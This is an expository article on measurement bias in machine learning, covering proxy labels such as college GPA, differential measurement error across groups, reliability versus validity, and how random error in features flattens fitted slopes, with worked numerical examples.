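# Measurement bias from proxy labels and features in machine learning

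## Constructs, proxies and systematic measurement error

Measurement bias in machine learning is systematic error that arises when people choose, collect or compute the data behind a predictive model. Such a model learns from past cases. For example, a bank that wants to know which applicants will repay a loan gathers records of earlier borrowers. Each record holds features, the values the model takes as input (income, occupation, debts), and a label, the value it predicts (repaid or not). A training algorithm looks for a function that predicts the label from the features with as little error as possible, and the bank applies that function to new applicants.

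Banks, hospitals and universities want to know a person's creditworthiness, need for care or success as a student, but no database holds these attributes. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An organisation can instead record a proxy, a concrete quantity that stands in for the construct. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the credit score as a proxy for creditworthiness.

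A proxy can serve as a feature or as a label. A lender might use days worked in the past three years as a feature that stands for job stability. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that this choice counts against women who took maternity leave. A university might use grade point average as a label that stands for student success. Student success is then the intended outcome, and any systematic difference between it and the label is label bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* uses the term "measurement bias" only for features, while Suresh and Guttag apply it to both features and labels, so under their usage label bias is a form of measurement bias.

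### How a proxy goes wrong

Suresh and Guttag list three ways a proxy can cause harm. First, the proxy may oversimplify the construct. A grade point average, for example, captures one kind of success and ignores others that some students achieve. Second, the method of measurement may vary between groups. If a company judges factory work by counting errors and watches one plant more closely than the rest, it will find more errors there, and may then watch that plant even more closely. Third, the accuracy of the measurement may vary between groups. Medical datasets often use a diagnosis as a proxy for having a condition, but doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups of patients. Statisticians call an error differential when its size or direction differs between groups, as in the factory and diagnosis examples.

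Faulty computation can do the same damage even when the records are accurate. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a case Human Rights Watch reported about Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window that began when the claim was submitted. If a claimant was paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29, both payments could fall inside one window, and the system would then treat a £1,000 monthly salary as £2,000 and cut the benefit. Every payment was recorded correctly, but whether a claimant's income was overstated depended on their payday.

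### When more data helps

Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical cases to distinguish this problem from others also called "biased data". In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she collects more and retrains the model, which improves. In the second, her co-worker, who is hiring lab technicians, trains a model on résumés to predict the ratings that people gave the candidates. The model rarely predicts that a woman is suitable, and it does not improve when he collects more examples of women.

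The researcher's labels were sound, but she had too few of them because of how she sampled the population. This fault is under-representation, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. The co-worker's fault was in using a proxy, somebody's opinion of a candidate's qualification, for the construct, the candidate's actual qualification. Each new résumé was labeled the same way, so it had the same kind of error. Sampling and measurement are separate steps in producing a dataset, so fixing one does not fix the other.

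Historical bias, by contrast, exists when the data are accurate and well sampled but the world they describe is itself the problem. In 2018, women made up 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives. Suresh and Guttag (2019) use this figure in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, to ask what an image search for "CEO" should return. Results with 5 percent women would contain no measurement error, but whether a search engine should show them is a question of values that better measurement will not settle.

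In practice, historical bias and measurement bias can be hard to distinguish. Suppose that women receive lower ratings than men in the hiring data. The raters may have misjudged equally qualified women, or the women may have had fewer chances to acquire the skills. The ratings would look the same in either case. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the choice between these explanations to an assumption about the world. One can assume that the groups are equal in the construct, in which case a gap in the data may be measurement error, or that the data measure the construct accurately, in which case the gap is real. Deciding between them would require further evidence about actual qualification.

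In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the hypothetical stories about the two co-workers. They used seven datasets common in fairness research. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of favourable cases that the model correctly identifies. A gap of zero means equal treatment on this measure.

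| Dataset and groups | No damage | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | 80% of favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by gender) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| NIH (chest X-rays, by gender) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Folktables (employment, by ethnicity) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

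On the Adult data, changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels did as much harm as deleting every woman from the training set. Neither kind of damage had much effect on COMPAS or Folktables. Ceccon and colleagues also found that, in six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out altogether than when it was included in full with a fifth of its favourable labels wrong. Most of those differences, however, were within the spread between training runs. The experiment treats the original labels as the truth, though some are already questionable proxies. COMPAS, for example, records whether a person was arrested again, which is not the same as reoffending. The table therefore shows the effect of added label error, but not how much error the datasets already contained.

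### What a model learns from an imperfect label

A little algebra explains why the co-worker's extra résumés were useless. Write Y* for the intended outcome, Y for the label and B for the difference between them:

Y = Y* + B

Let X stand for the features. With enough data and enough flexibility, a model that minimises the usual measures of error will predict, for each value of X, the average label among people with those features. Statisticians write this average as E[Y | X]. Averaging both sides of the equation gives

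E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[B | X]

The first term on the right is what the user wants. The second is the average error among people with the same feature values. Training uses only the sum, so a model that fits the label perfectly reproduces both terms, and a larger dataset of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the same sum.

The amount of harm depends on E[B | X]. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the harmless case with a person's height. Repeated measurements with a decent ruler scatter randomly around the true value, and their average approaches it. If a label's error averages to zero at every value of X, the second term vanishes and the model converges on the right answer, but its estimates are less precise. When the noise in the label is unrelated to the outcome and has as much variance as the outcome has around its prediction, the user needs about twice as many cases for an equally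 precise estimate.

Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not remove these errors. If everyone added exactly two centimetres, every prediction would be two centimetres too high, but the ranking of people by height would not change. Because men add more, the error also widens the apparent height difference between men and women. A model trained on the profiles would learn this systematic error, which varies by group, as though it were a fact about height.

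Random measurement error can bias a model when the label is a yes or a no. In their 2019 version, Suresh and Guttag wrote that if measurement only adds random noise, a model's parameters will converge to the values that correct measurement would give. That holds for a numerical label whose errors average to zero at every value of X. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that it generally fails for a binary label. At each value of X, the rate a model learns equals the true rate plus the share of people with a false yes minus the share with a false no, so the errors cancel only if both kinds are equally common at every value of X.

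Recording errors that are equally likely for everyone distort the recorded rates but preserve the order of people by risk. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong answer for 10 percent of people, whoever they are. If the true rate is 20 percent, 2 percent of people get a false no and 8 percent a false yes, so the recorded rate is 26 percent. If the true rate is 80 percent, the recorded rate is 74 percent. The errors move every rate toward one half, and the relative distortion is largest for rare outcomes. For a condition that affects 1 percent of people, a 2 percent error rate makes the recorded rate nearly three times the true one. Gruber and colleagues note that a bigger sample does not reduce this bias.

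### A worked example

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who have some condition, a true rate of 20 percent. The label never marks a healthy person as ill, but it records only 90 percent of true cases in the first group and 60 percent in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Cases the label records | 180 | 120 |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
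| Recorded rate | 18% | 12% |
| Average error, E[B given group] | −2 points | −8 points |

A model is calibrated to its label if, for example, 12 percent of the people it assigns a 12 percent risk carry the label. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups are ill, but only 18 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second carry the label. A model perfectly calibrated within each group will predict average risks of 18 and 12 percent, understating the second group's true rate by 8 points. If group is the model's only feature and a clinic offers treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 15 percent, everyone in the first group qualifies and nobody in the second does.

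More data reduces the random error in the second group's recorded rate but doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 people, chance would typically move the rate by up to about 2 points in either direction. With 100,000 people, it would move the rate by up to about 0.2 points, still centred on 12 percent. The standard check on a model doesn't expose the fault either. Developers normally test predictions against data they have held back, but the labels in that data miss the same 40 percent of cases, so the model passes. This is why *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes the prediction of mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other mechanisms of algorithmic bias. Dividing 12 percent by 0.6, the share of ill people who are recorded as ill, would recover the right rate, but finding that share requires a second, better measurement of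 who is ill.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used a US national health survey that asked participants whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes and also tested their blood. They trained a model on the doctors' diagnoses alone and compared its predictions with a fuller label that also counted positive blood tests. The model understated risk in every group, and did so most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Some understatement was inevitable, because the fuller label can only add cases to the diagnoses. Clinics should worry about the differences between groups, which were not inevitable.

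### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Validity is the degree to which the measure captures what its users say it captures. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable, but its constant error makes it less valid. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as judges, likewise treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

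High reliability is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate. The error B has a stable part S, which would recur on a second measurement, and a passing part, which would not. Reliability is the variance of Y* + S divided by the variance of Y. The numerator includes the stable error as well as the true value Y*, so a measure can be highly reliable because its errors repeat.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reprinted data from a 1930s study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive with both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The ratings had reliabilities of .74 to .89, but they correlated at only .10 to .16 with the test scores for the same trait. The test's low reliability, .28 to .42, explains part of this, but the two measures could still have correlated at around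 .5. Ratings of *different* traits correlated with each other at .63 to .78, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities. The children seem to have based all four ratings on a general impression of each classmate.

Unreliability is easier to detect than a stable error because it shows up when the measurement is repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Even without a theory of good teaching, anyone can see that something is wrong with those scores. Labels that people assign can contain both kinds of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a product of the property in question and of the cognitive, contextual and social factors that shaped the annotator's answer. Averaging over more annotators removes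 their individual errors but not the errors they share.

To validate a measure, an investigator has to compare it with something else, which may be no better. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, which are themselves based on small pieces of behaviour, such as a patient straightening a desk blotter. They still thought proxies could be useful. People first trusted the thermometer, for example, because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more consistent than that sense and fitted better with everything else physicists learned about heat, so people came to trust the thermometer when the two disagreed.

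## College GPA as the label for student success

A university that wants to predict student success often uses grade point average (GPA), the mean of a student's course grades on a numerical scale, as its label. The registrar already holds GPA, so it costs nothing to collect, and it is available after a single term. It also combines the judgments of dozens of instructors, so one harsh marker has little effect.

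A GPA leaves out some kinds of success, as Kizilcec and Lee (2020) also point out in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, and it includes several things other than success, which enter at each step of its production.

### How a college produces a GPA

A student's GPA depends partly on which courses they choose. In 2025 Harvard's dean of undergraduate education surveyed faculty and students about grading. Claybaugh (2025) reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that students feel compelled to take courses that seem to guarantee an A over courses they would find more valuable or interesting. A high GPA may therefore partly reflect cautious course selection.

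Instructors then decide what work earns which grade. Harvard students complained that standards differed between subjects, courses and even sections of one course, and Claybaugh's preliminary look at the data suggested they may be right. About half of the faculty surveyed said they cannot award the grades students have earned. Faculty compete for enrolments and worry about student evaluations, and students contest their marks. Some faculty also grade effort, and in a few courses everyone who completes the assigned work gets an A.

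A common American grading scale converts these judgments to numbers, with an A worth 4.0, an A-minus 3.7, a B-plus 3.3 and a B 3.0. An instructor who scored two students at 94 and 99 may give both an A. Harvard awards no A-plus, so work that exceeds the standard for an A still earns only 4.0.

Finally the college weights each grade *g* by the course's credits *c* and takes the average:

GPA = (c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

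A course's credits roughly reflect the hours it takes, which may have little to do with how much it matters later in the student's life. Harvard, for example, excludes from GPA any courses graded only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and courses taken at MIT or abroad, so a student who expects to struggle in a subject can sometimes keep it out of the average.

Averaging removes some of the error. If luck moves a single grade by about 0.4 points in either direction, its effect on the average of 32 courses, the usual number for four years at four courses a term, is about 0.4/√32, or 0.07 points. Leniency does not shrink this way if a student keeps choosing lenient courses, so a GPA can be highly reliable and still contain a good deal of it. In the notation Y = Y* + B, the error B in a GPA is roughly the average leniency of the chosen courses, plus a small remainder of luck, minus whatever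 the ceiling at 4.0 cut off.

### Equal work, different labels

Two equally able students, Maya and Daniel, might each hand in work that an independent marker would score at 92, 90, 87 and 85 out of 100. Maya's instructors require a 90 for an A and an 85 for an A-minus. Daniel's require a 95 for an A, a 90 for an A-minus and an 85 for a B-plus.

| Quality of the work | Maya's grade | Daniel's grade |
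|---|---|---|
| 92 | A (4.0) | A-minus (3.7) |
| 90 | A (4.0) | A-minus (3.7) |
| 87 | A-minus (3.7) | B-plus (3.3) |
| 85 | A-minus (3.7) | B-plus (3.3) |
| GPA with equal credits | 3.85 | 3.50 |

If the university defines success as a GPA of 3.7 or more, Maya is a success and Daniel is a failure. Credit weights could also change Daniel's GPA. It would be 3.43 if his two better courses carried two credits each and the others four, and 3.57 if the credits were reversed. A model trained on thousands of such students will learn which features distinguish students like Maya from students like Daniel. If strict grading is common in engineering, an applicant's interest in engineering will count against them.

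One remedy is to compare students with their classmates. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) recommended the average percentile rank, which is roughly the share of a class at or below a student, averaged over all courses. An A-minus counts as 3.7 in a GPA regardless of how classmates did, but its percentile rank depends on their grades. In a course of 100 where 20 students get an A and 80 an A-minus, an A-minus puts a student at about the 40th percentile. If 70 get an A and 30 an A-minus, it puts the student at about the 15th.

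For the class of 2025, the rankings by GPA and by percentile had a correlation of about 0.94, which suggests that differences in grading leniency change most Harvard students' rank only a little. This supports GPA, but percentile rank is itself distorted by the strength of a student's classmates, so the agreement doesn't prove that GPA is accurate. The committee considered whether the switch might favour some fields of study over others, and said that deciding which ranking was fair would take "some notion of ground truth to compare against, which we don't have".

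### Predicting grades with and without race

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) used college grades as the measure of success in a study of admissions. They concluded that a college that cares about racial equity should not hide race from its predictive model. They wrote that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", which is the procedure that turns past records into predictions.

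Suppose a college wants students who will earn high grades and also wants to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. However much weight it gives to the second aim, it will prefer the applicant with higher expected grades when it compares two from the same group. It therefore needs the most accurate ranking it can get within each group. Its preference for equity determines how far down each list it goes, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, but doesn't change the predictions.

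A race-blind model can get the ranking within a group wrong. In a hypothetical applicant pool, 80 percent of applicants belong to group A and 20 percent to group B. The model's only inputs are whether an applicant had high grades in high school and whether they had a high test score. Applicants with neither have an expected college GPA of 3.0. In group A, a high test score adds 0.3 and high grades add 0.1. In group B, a high test score adds 0.1 and high grades add 0.3. If both features are equally common in the two groups, the model will add 0.26 for a high test score and 0.14 for high grades, which is closer to the pattern in group A because that group is larger.

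| Applicant from group B | Race-blind prediction | Race-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High school grades, ordinary test score | 3.14 | 3.30 |
| High test score, ordinary school grades | 3.26 | 3.10 |

If a college has one place left for group B, the blind model would lead it to pick the second applicant, while the aware model would lead it to pick the first, who can expect to do better. Using the aware model, the college gets higher grades from the same number of group B students, or can admit more of them without lowering the average. Kleinberg and colleagues found in their admissions example that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) similarly argues that leaving out group identifiers and sensitive features makes predictions less certain and may widen disparities.

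How much race adds to predictions varies in practice. Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, concluded that leaving race out introduces no notable bias and may even improve fairness. Sanchez works for ACT, which sells one of the admission tests that the paper recommends using. But Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, also cite two earlier studies, one at a large research university and one at Virginia's community colleges, in which including sensitive attributes barely changed accuracy. Those results are compatible with the argument, because they suggest that race added little information beyond what the other features already provided.

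The label is the more serious problem. The argument shows how to use an accurate prediction of grades, but a college that wants to predict success has to assume that grades measure it equally well in both groups. Suppose grades understate the success of everyone in group B by 0.3 points. A race-aware model will reproduce that shortfall in its predictions. It will still rank applicants within group B correctly, and the college can correct the error by lowering group B's cut-off by 0.3, if it knows the size of the shortfall. Now suppose the shortfall affects only those group B students who work long hours to pay their fees. The ranking within the group will also be wrong, and no choice of cut-off can fix it. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same four economists, addresses faulty training data directly, with a model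 of regulation in which the data can contain many kinds of bias.

### What a gap in grades may contain

Kizilcec and Lee doubt that gaps in GPA between demographic groups reflect true differences in college success. They write that grader bias, stereotype threat, and barriers such as poor access to learning resources can lower the grades of historically disadvantaged students. Stereotype threat is the worry that one will confirm a bad stereotype about one's group, which can itself hurt performance.

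Biased grading, stereotype threat and unaffordable textbooks affect GPA in different ways. A biased grader gives the same essay a lower mark, so the mark is wrong. A student under stereotype threat knows more than their exam answers show, so the mark is accurate for the answers but understates the student's knowledge. A student who could not afford the textbook may have learned less, in which case the grade accurately records an unfair situation. This is historical bias rather than measurement bias, unless the university wants to know what the student could have done with the book. The university has to define success before anyone can work out how much of a gap in GPA is error.

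Kizilcec and Lee do not estimate how much each mechanism contributes, and the contributions surely differ between colleges. Harvard's grading committee reported that students from under-resourced high schools do not have significantly lower GPAs. The barriers might matter little there, or the grades might be too compressed to show a difference, since two-thirds of Harvard's letter grades are flat A's.

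### Other labels for success

First-year GPA is the earliest available measure of college GPA. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) used first-year grades to compare admission criteria at several highly selective colleges. After adjusting for race, gender and socioeconomic status, the slope between standardized test scores and first-year grades was four times the slope for high-school GPA. This is some evidence that first-year grades measure academic skill, because grades that reflected only lenient grading and luck would not correlate with standardized test scores. But first-year grades penalise students who start badly and recover. The admissions deans and recruiters whom Harvard consulted cared much more about the trend in a student's grades than about the total.

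Graduation depends less than GPA on the difference between an A and a B, and colleges record it routinely, but it still has to be defined. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) describes a team that wanted to predict dropout but found it hard to define, because students often leave college intending to return. The team instead predicted whether a student would complete any college-level credential within six years. Under this label, a student who finishes in the seventh year counts as a failure, and one who barely passes counts the same as the best in the class.

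Bar passage is available only for law graduates. Candidates in one state sit the same exam, which removes differences in grading between instructors, but the exam tests fitness for a licence, and states set different pass marks. Employment and earnings are closer to what many students want from a degree, but they take years to observe and depend on the local economy, employers' prejudices and career choice. Earnings also don't measure whether graduates are content.

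Three invented students show how much can turn on the choice.

| Student | First-year GPA | Final GPA | Degree within six years | Salary at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after a year to support family | 3.8 | None | No | $50,000 |
| Fails physics, recovers, becomes an engineer | 2.6 | 3.2 | Yes | $110,000 |
| Studies part-time for seven years, becomes a teacher | 3.5 | 3.7 | No | $60,000 |

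The first student has the highest first-year GPA, the third has the highest final GPA, and the second does best on the other two labels. A model trained on any one label would favour applicants who resemble the student who does best on that label.

Denmark ranks most university applicants by their high-school grades, but applicants can also ask for a person to assess them. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen et al., 2025) reports that students admitted through this second route were older and had lower grade averages, yet graduated at higher rates. These students chose the second route, so they may have been unusually determined. Still, a system that treated grades as success would have ranked them low despite their higher graduation rates.

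Nielsen and colleagues trained their own models to predict completion and compared the predictions with the grades students later earned. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.42. They are low partly because the predictions were inaccurate, so they understate how closely grades and completion agree. Given one student who finished and one who didn't, the best models ranked the finisher higher only about 70 percent of the time. Even if grades and completion agreed perfectly, such rough predictions would correlate only modestly with either.

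The choice of label does not always matter. In *Efficacy versus Equity*, Black, Cortes and Lincove simulated what would happen if Texas, which admits students by their rank in their high-school class, also required test scores. Enrolment of minority students fell significantly, while college GPA and four-year graduation both barely improved, so a policymaker would have reached the same conclusion using either measure as the label.

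All of these labels measure how well a student does, but a university may want to know how much a student *gains* by attending. A student with a high predicted salary might earn well anywhere, so the prediction alone does not show that this college would help. Riehl (2018) studied a redesign of Colombia's national admission exam and its effects on later earnings. The benefit of attending a better college varied widely, and for some low-income students it was negative. Narrowing the gap in exam scores could therefore harm low-income students if the exam cannot identify who would benefit.

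### Errors in predicting degree completion

Gándara and colleagues trained models to predict degrees instead of grades. They used a national survey that followed American tenth-graders from 2002, and kept the 15,244 students who attended four-year colleges. The label was whether a student held a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. The 27 features included grades, family background and characteristics of the high school. For their main results, they dropped students with missing data, trained four common types of model on 80 percent of the remaining students and tested them on the other 20 percent. They repeated this over 30 random splits, and accuracy averaged 77 percent.

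The errors fell differently on different groups. The figures below are for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who earned a degree | 73% | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Students predicted to earn one | 89% | 84% | 60% | 61% |
| Degree earners predicted to fail (false negatives) | 6% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-earners predicted to succeed (false positives) | 73% | 65% | 33% | 28% |

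The model exaggerated the difference between groups. White students were 16 points more likely than Black students to earn a degree, but the predictions put them 24 points ahead. Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. Yet combining the error rates with the completion rates in the table gives an overall accuracy of about 73 percent for White students and 75 or 76 percent for the others. The groups differ mainly in the direction of the errors, with the model more likely to overpredict success for White and Asian students and underpredict it for Black and Hispanic students.

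Error rates can differ between groups even if every label is correct. A model of this kind predicts a degree whenever the estimated chance is above one half. Most students in a group with a high average chance are above that line, including many who will not finish, while more students in a group with a lower average fall below it, including some who will. Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence of label bias, though they matter a great deal to the students. If a college uses the predictions for admissions, it will turn away Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated. If it uses them to offer tutoring, it will miss about two-thirds of the White students who need help.

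The team then tried four methods of reducing the disparities. Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups did very little, which suggests that a shortage of such examples was not the main problem. Altering the features to carry less information about race helped somewhat, especially for Black students. Building a fairness constraint into training helped most. None of these three methods lowered accuracy by more than a point or two. The fourth method, training a second model to correct the first, reduced the gaps in error rates and raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, an oddly large gain for a method designed to add a constraint. No method eliminated the disparities.

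### Grades and life after college

If GPA measured success broadly, it should predict what happens to graduates. Harvard's grading committee examined the first jobs and graduate-school places of three recent classes and found no sign that a high GPA was an absolute requirement for the most sought-after ones. Graduates hired by six leading finance and consulting firms had a median GPA of 3.89, compared with 3.82 for those hired elsewhere. The median at five leading technology firms was 3.82. In the latest year, the finance and consulting firms hired graduates with GPAs as low as 3.12.

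These figures are weaker evidence than they look. When most students have GPAs close to 4.0, there is little variation in GPA for any outcome to correlate with. The committee was also trying to persuade students and faculty that lower grades would do no harm, so it had a reason to play down the importance of GPA. A first job is also an incomplete measure of career success.

A strong relation between GPA and jobs would also be hard to interpret, because employers who select on GPA create one whether or not grades measure anything useful. The committee cites national data showing that the share of employers who screen by GPA has fallen to 42 percent, from 73 percent before the pandemic. Only 3 percent of employers' job postings at Harvard set a minimum GPA. Law and medical schools still care about grades, but one law school dean told Harvard that grades were "almost useless", and admissions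 committees said they had to rely on entrance tests more than they would like.

### Grade compression

The deans were complaining about how many students now have top marks. In Claybaugh's report, A's made up 24 percent of Harvard College grades in 2005, 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025. The GPA cut-off for the highest graduation honours reached 3.989. Harvard is not unusual among selective colleges. Hartman (2026) reports in *A Is for Average* that a Duke graduate needed a 3.63 GPA to finish in the top quarter of the class 25 years ago. In 2026, graduates needed a 3.89 in engineering and a 3.95 in arts and sciences.

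Grades may have risen because students improved. Harvard students reported spending 6.3 hours a week outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But nearly all the faculty Claybaugh surveyed expressed serious concern about grading and saw a mismatch between the grades and the quality of the work. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026), a Harvard instructor, notes that A's in philosophy courses rose from 30 percent to 66 percent in ten years, and it is hard to believe that the essays improved that fast.

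Compression makes GPA a less reliable label even if every student deserves the grade, because luck then accounts for a larger share of the differences between students. Suppose students' underlying averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and luck has one of 0.07, as in the earlier calculation. The reliability of GPA is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.005), or about 0.95. If the underlying standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and luck stays the same, reliability drops to about 0.67. Harvard's committee likewise complained that small differences between Harvard students' GPAs near 4.0 reflect random noise more than performance, and that eligibility for top honours had come to depend on the fifth decimal place.

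The share of A's at Harvard fell to 53.4 percent in the term when Claybaugh's report came out, according to Fox News, citing the student newspaper. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that in 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of A's in each course at 20 percent of the students plus four. They also voted 498 to 157 to replace GPA with average percentile rank for deciding honours and prizes. Both changes take effect in fall 2027.

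The cap should spread grades out again, but it also makes them depend on class size, which has nothing to do with success. An instructor can give A's to six students in a class of 10, or 60 percent, but to only 24 in a class of 100. The cap is also changing what some instructors assess. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) found performance-based arts courses moving from "vibes-based" grading to more concrete measures, and some considering dropping letter grades, which would remove those courses from the GPA.

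By November 2026, Yale had a proposal to cap A's, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). In October, The Daily Pennsylvanian's *As other Ivy Leagues rein in grade inflation* (2026) reported that Penn had not settled on a policy. Princeton and Wellesley both tried caps, but their faculties voted to lift them within ten years.

Each such change alters the label even if the students stay the same. A fixed cut-off of 3.7 would have selected fewer than a quarter of Duke's graduates 25 years ago, but it selects far more than a quarter today. Once Harvard's cap begins, a model trained on its 2025 graduates will predict grades that the college no longer gives. Ranking students within their graduating class removes the drift that affects everyone, but Daniel still ranks behind a classmate whose work was no better.

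## Input features measured differently across groups

After choosing a label, such as first-year GPA, a college must choose features to predict it. Random error in a numerical label leaves predictions right on average, but random error in a feature makes the feature look less closely related to the outcome than the quality it measures is.

### How random error flattens a slope

Suppose a college wants to predict first-year grades, Y, from applicants' academic preparation, X*. It can't observe preparation, so it uses high-school GPA, X, which also contains an error U:

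X = X* + U

Assume that U is pure luck, averages zero and is unrelated to both preparation and college grades. The slope of the best straight line is the covariance of X and Y (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of X. Luck adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance. Therefore

fitted slope = true slope × var(X*) / (var(X*) + var(U))

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. When all the error in X is random, the fraction is the reliability of X. If preparation has a standard deviation of 0.4 grade points and luck has one of 0.2, the variances are 0.16 and 0.04, so the fraction is 0.8. If an extra point of preparation really adds 0.5 to college GPA, the college will find a slope of 0.4. If luck varies as much as preparation, it will find a slope of 0.25. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the flattening.

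The flatter slope is the right one for prediction. An applicant whose GPA is a point above average probably had some good luck, so the best guess is that their preparation is 0.8 points above average, which corresponds to 0.4 points in college. A college will make errors if it treats the slope as the effect of preparation or applies it to people whose grades contain a different amount of luck.

Error in one feature also changes the weight a model gives to others, so the weights partly reflect how accurately each feature is measured. If grades and test scores both reflect preparation and grades are noisier, the model will rely more on the scores.

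### When the error differs between groups

The simplest difference between groups is in the average error. Suppose that half of all applicants attend schools with lenient teachers, who add 0.3 to everyone's GPA, and that the two halves are equally well prepared. At the same recorded GPA, applicants from lenient schools are less prepared by 0.3 points, and their expected college GPA is 0.15 lower. For applicants with the average recorded GPA, a model that fits one line to everyone over-predicts college GPA by 0.075 at lenient schools and under-predicts it by 0.075 at strict ones.

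The amount of luck can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups have the same average preparation and the same average grades, 3.0 in both high school and college, but luck has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one group and 0.4 in the other. The correct slopes are 0.4 and 0.25, but a single line fitted to equal numbers from each group has a slope of about 0.31.

| Recorded high-school GPA | Expected college GPA, accurate records | Expected college GPA, noisy records | Prediction from one shared line |
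|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 3.32 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.2 | 2.68 | 2.80 | 2.75 |

The shared line is right on average for each group, so an audit that compares only group averages will find nothing wrong. But a selective college admits only top-ranked applicants, and among them the line over-predicts for those with noisy records and under-predicts for those with accurate ones.

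Even if grading is fair and has the same random error in both groups, a gap can arise when their average preparation differs. A high GPA is more likely to be luck in a group where high preparation is rarer. If GPA has a reliability of 0.8, the true slope is 0.5 and average preparation differs by 0.4 points, two applicants with the same GPA from different groups have expected college GPAs that differ by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.04. A single regression line fitted to both groups will slightly over-predict college GPA for the less prepared group.

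### High-school grades against test scores

Friedman and colleagues found that test scores predicted first-year grades much better than high-school GPA did among 14,620 students at several Ivy-Plus colleges, a group made up of the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Among students with similar backgrounds, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year GPAs 0.43 points higher than those with 1200. The gap between high-school GPAs of 4.0 and 3.2 is about as large among applicants, but it predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points. Test scores alone explained 19 percent of the variation in first-year GPA, and high-school GPA alone explained about 5 percent. Adding high-school GPA to test scores barely improved the prediction.

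Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, found the reverse in a large urban university system. Among students who entered between 2010 and 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in high-school GPA was four to six times more predictive of graduating within six years than the same increase in SAT scores. Their forecasts for students who entered between 2020 and 2024 lost relatively little accuracy when the models left out test scores.

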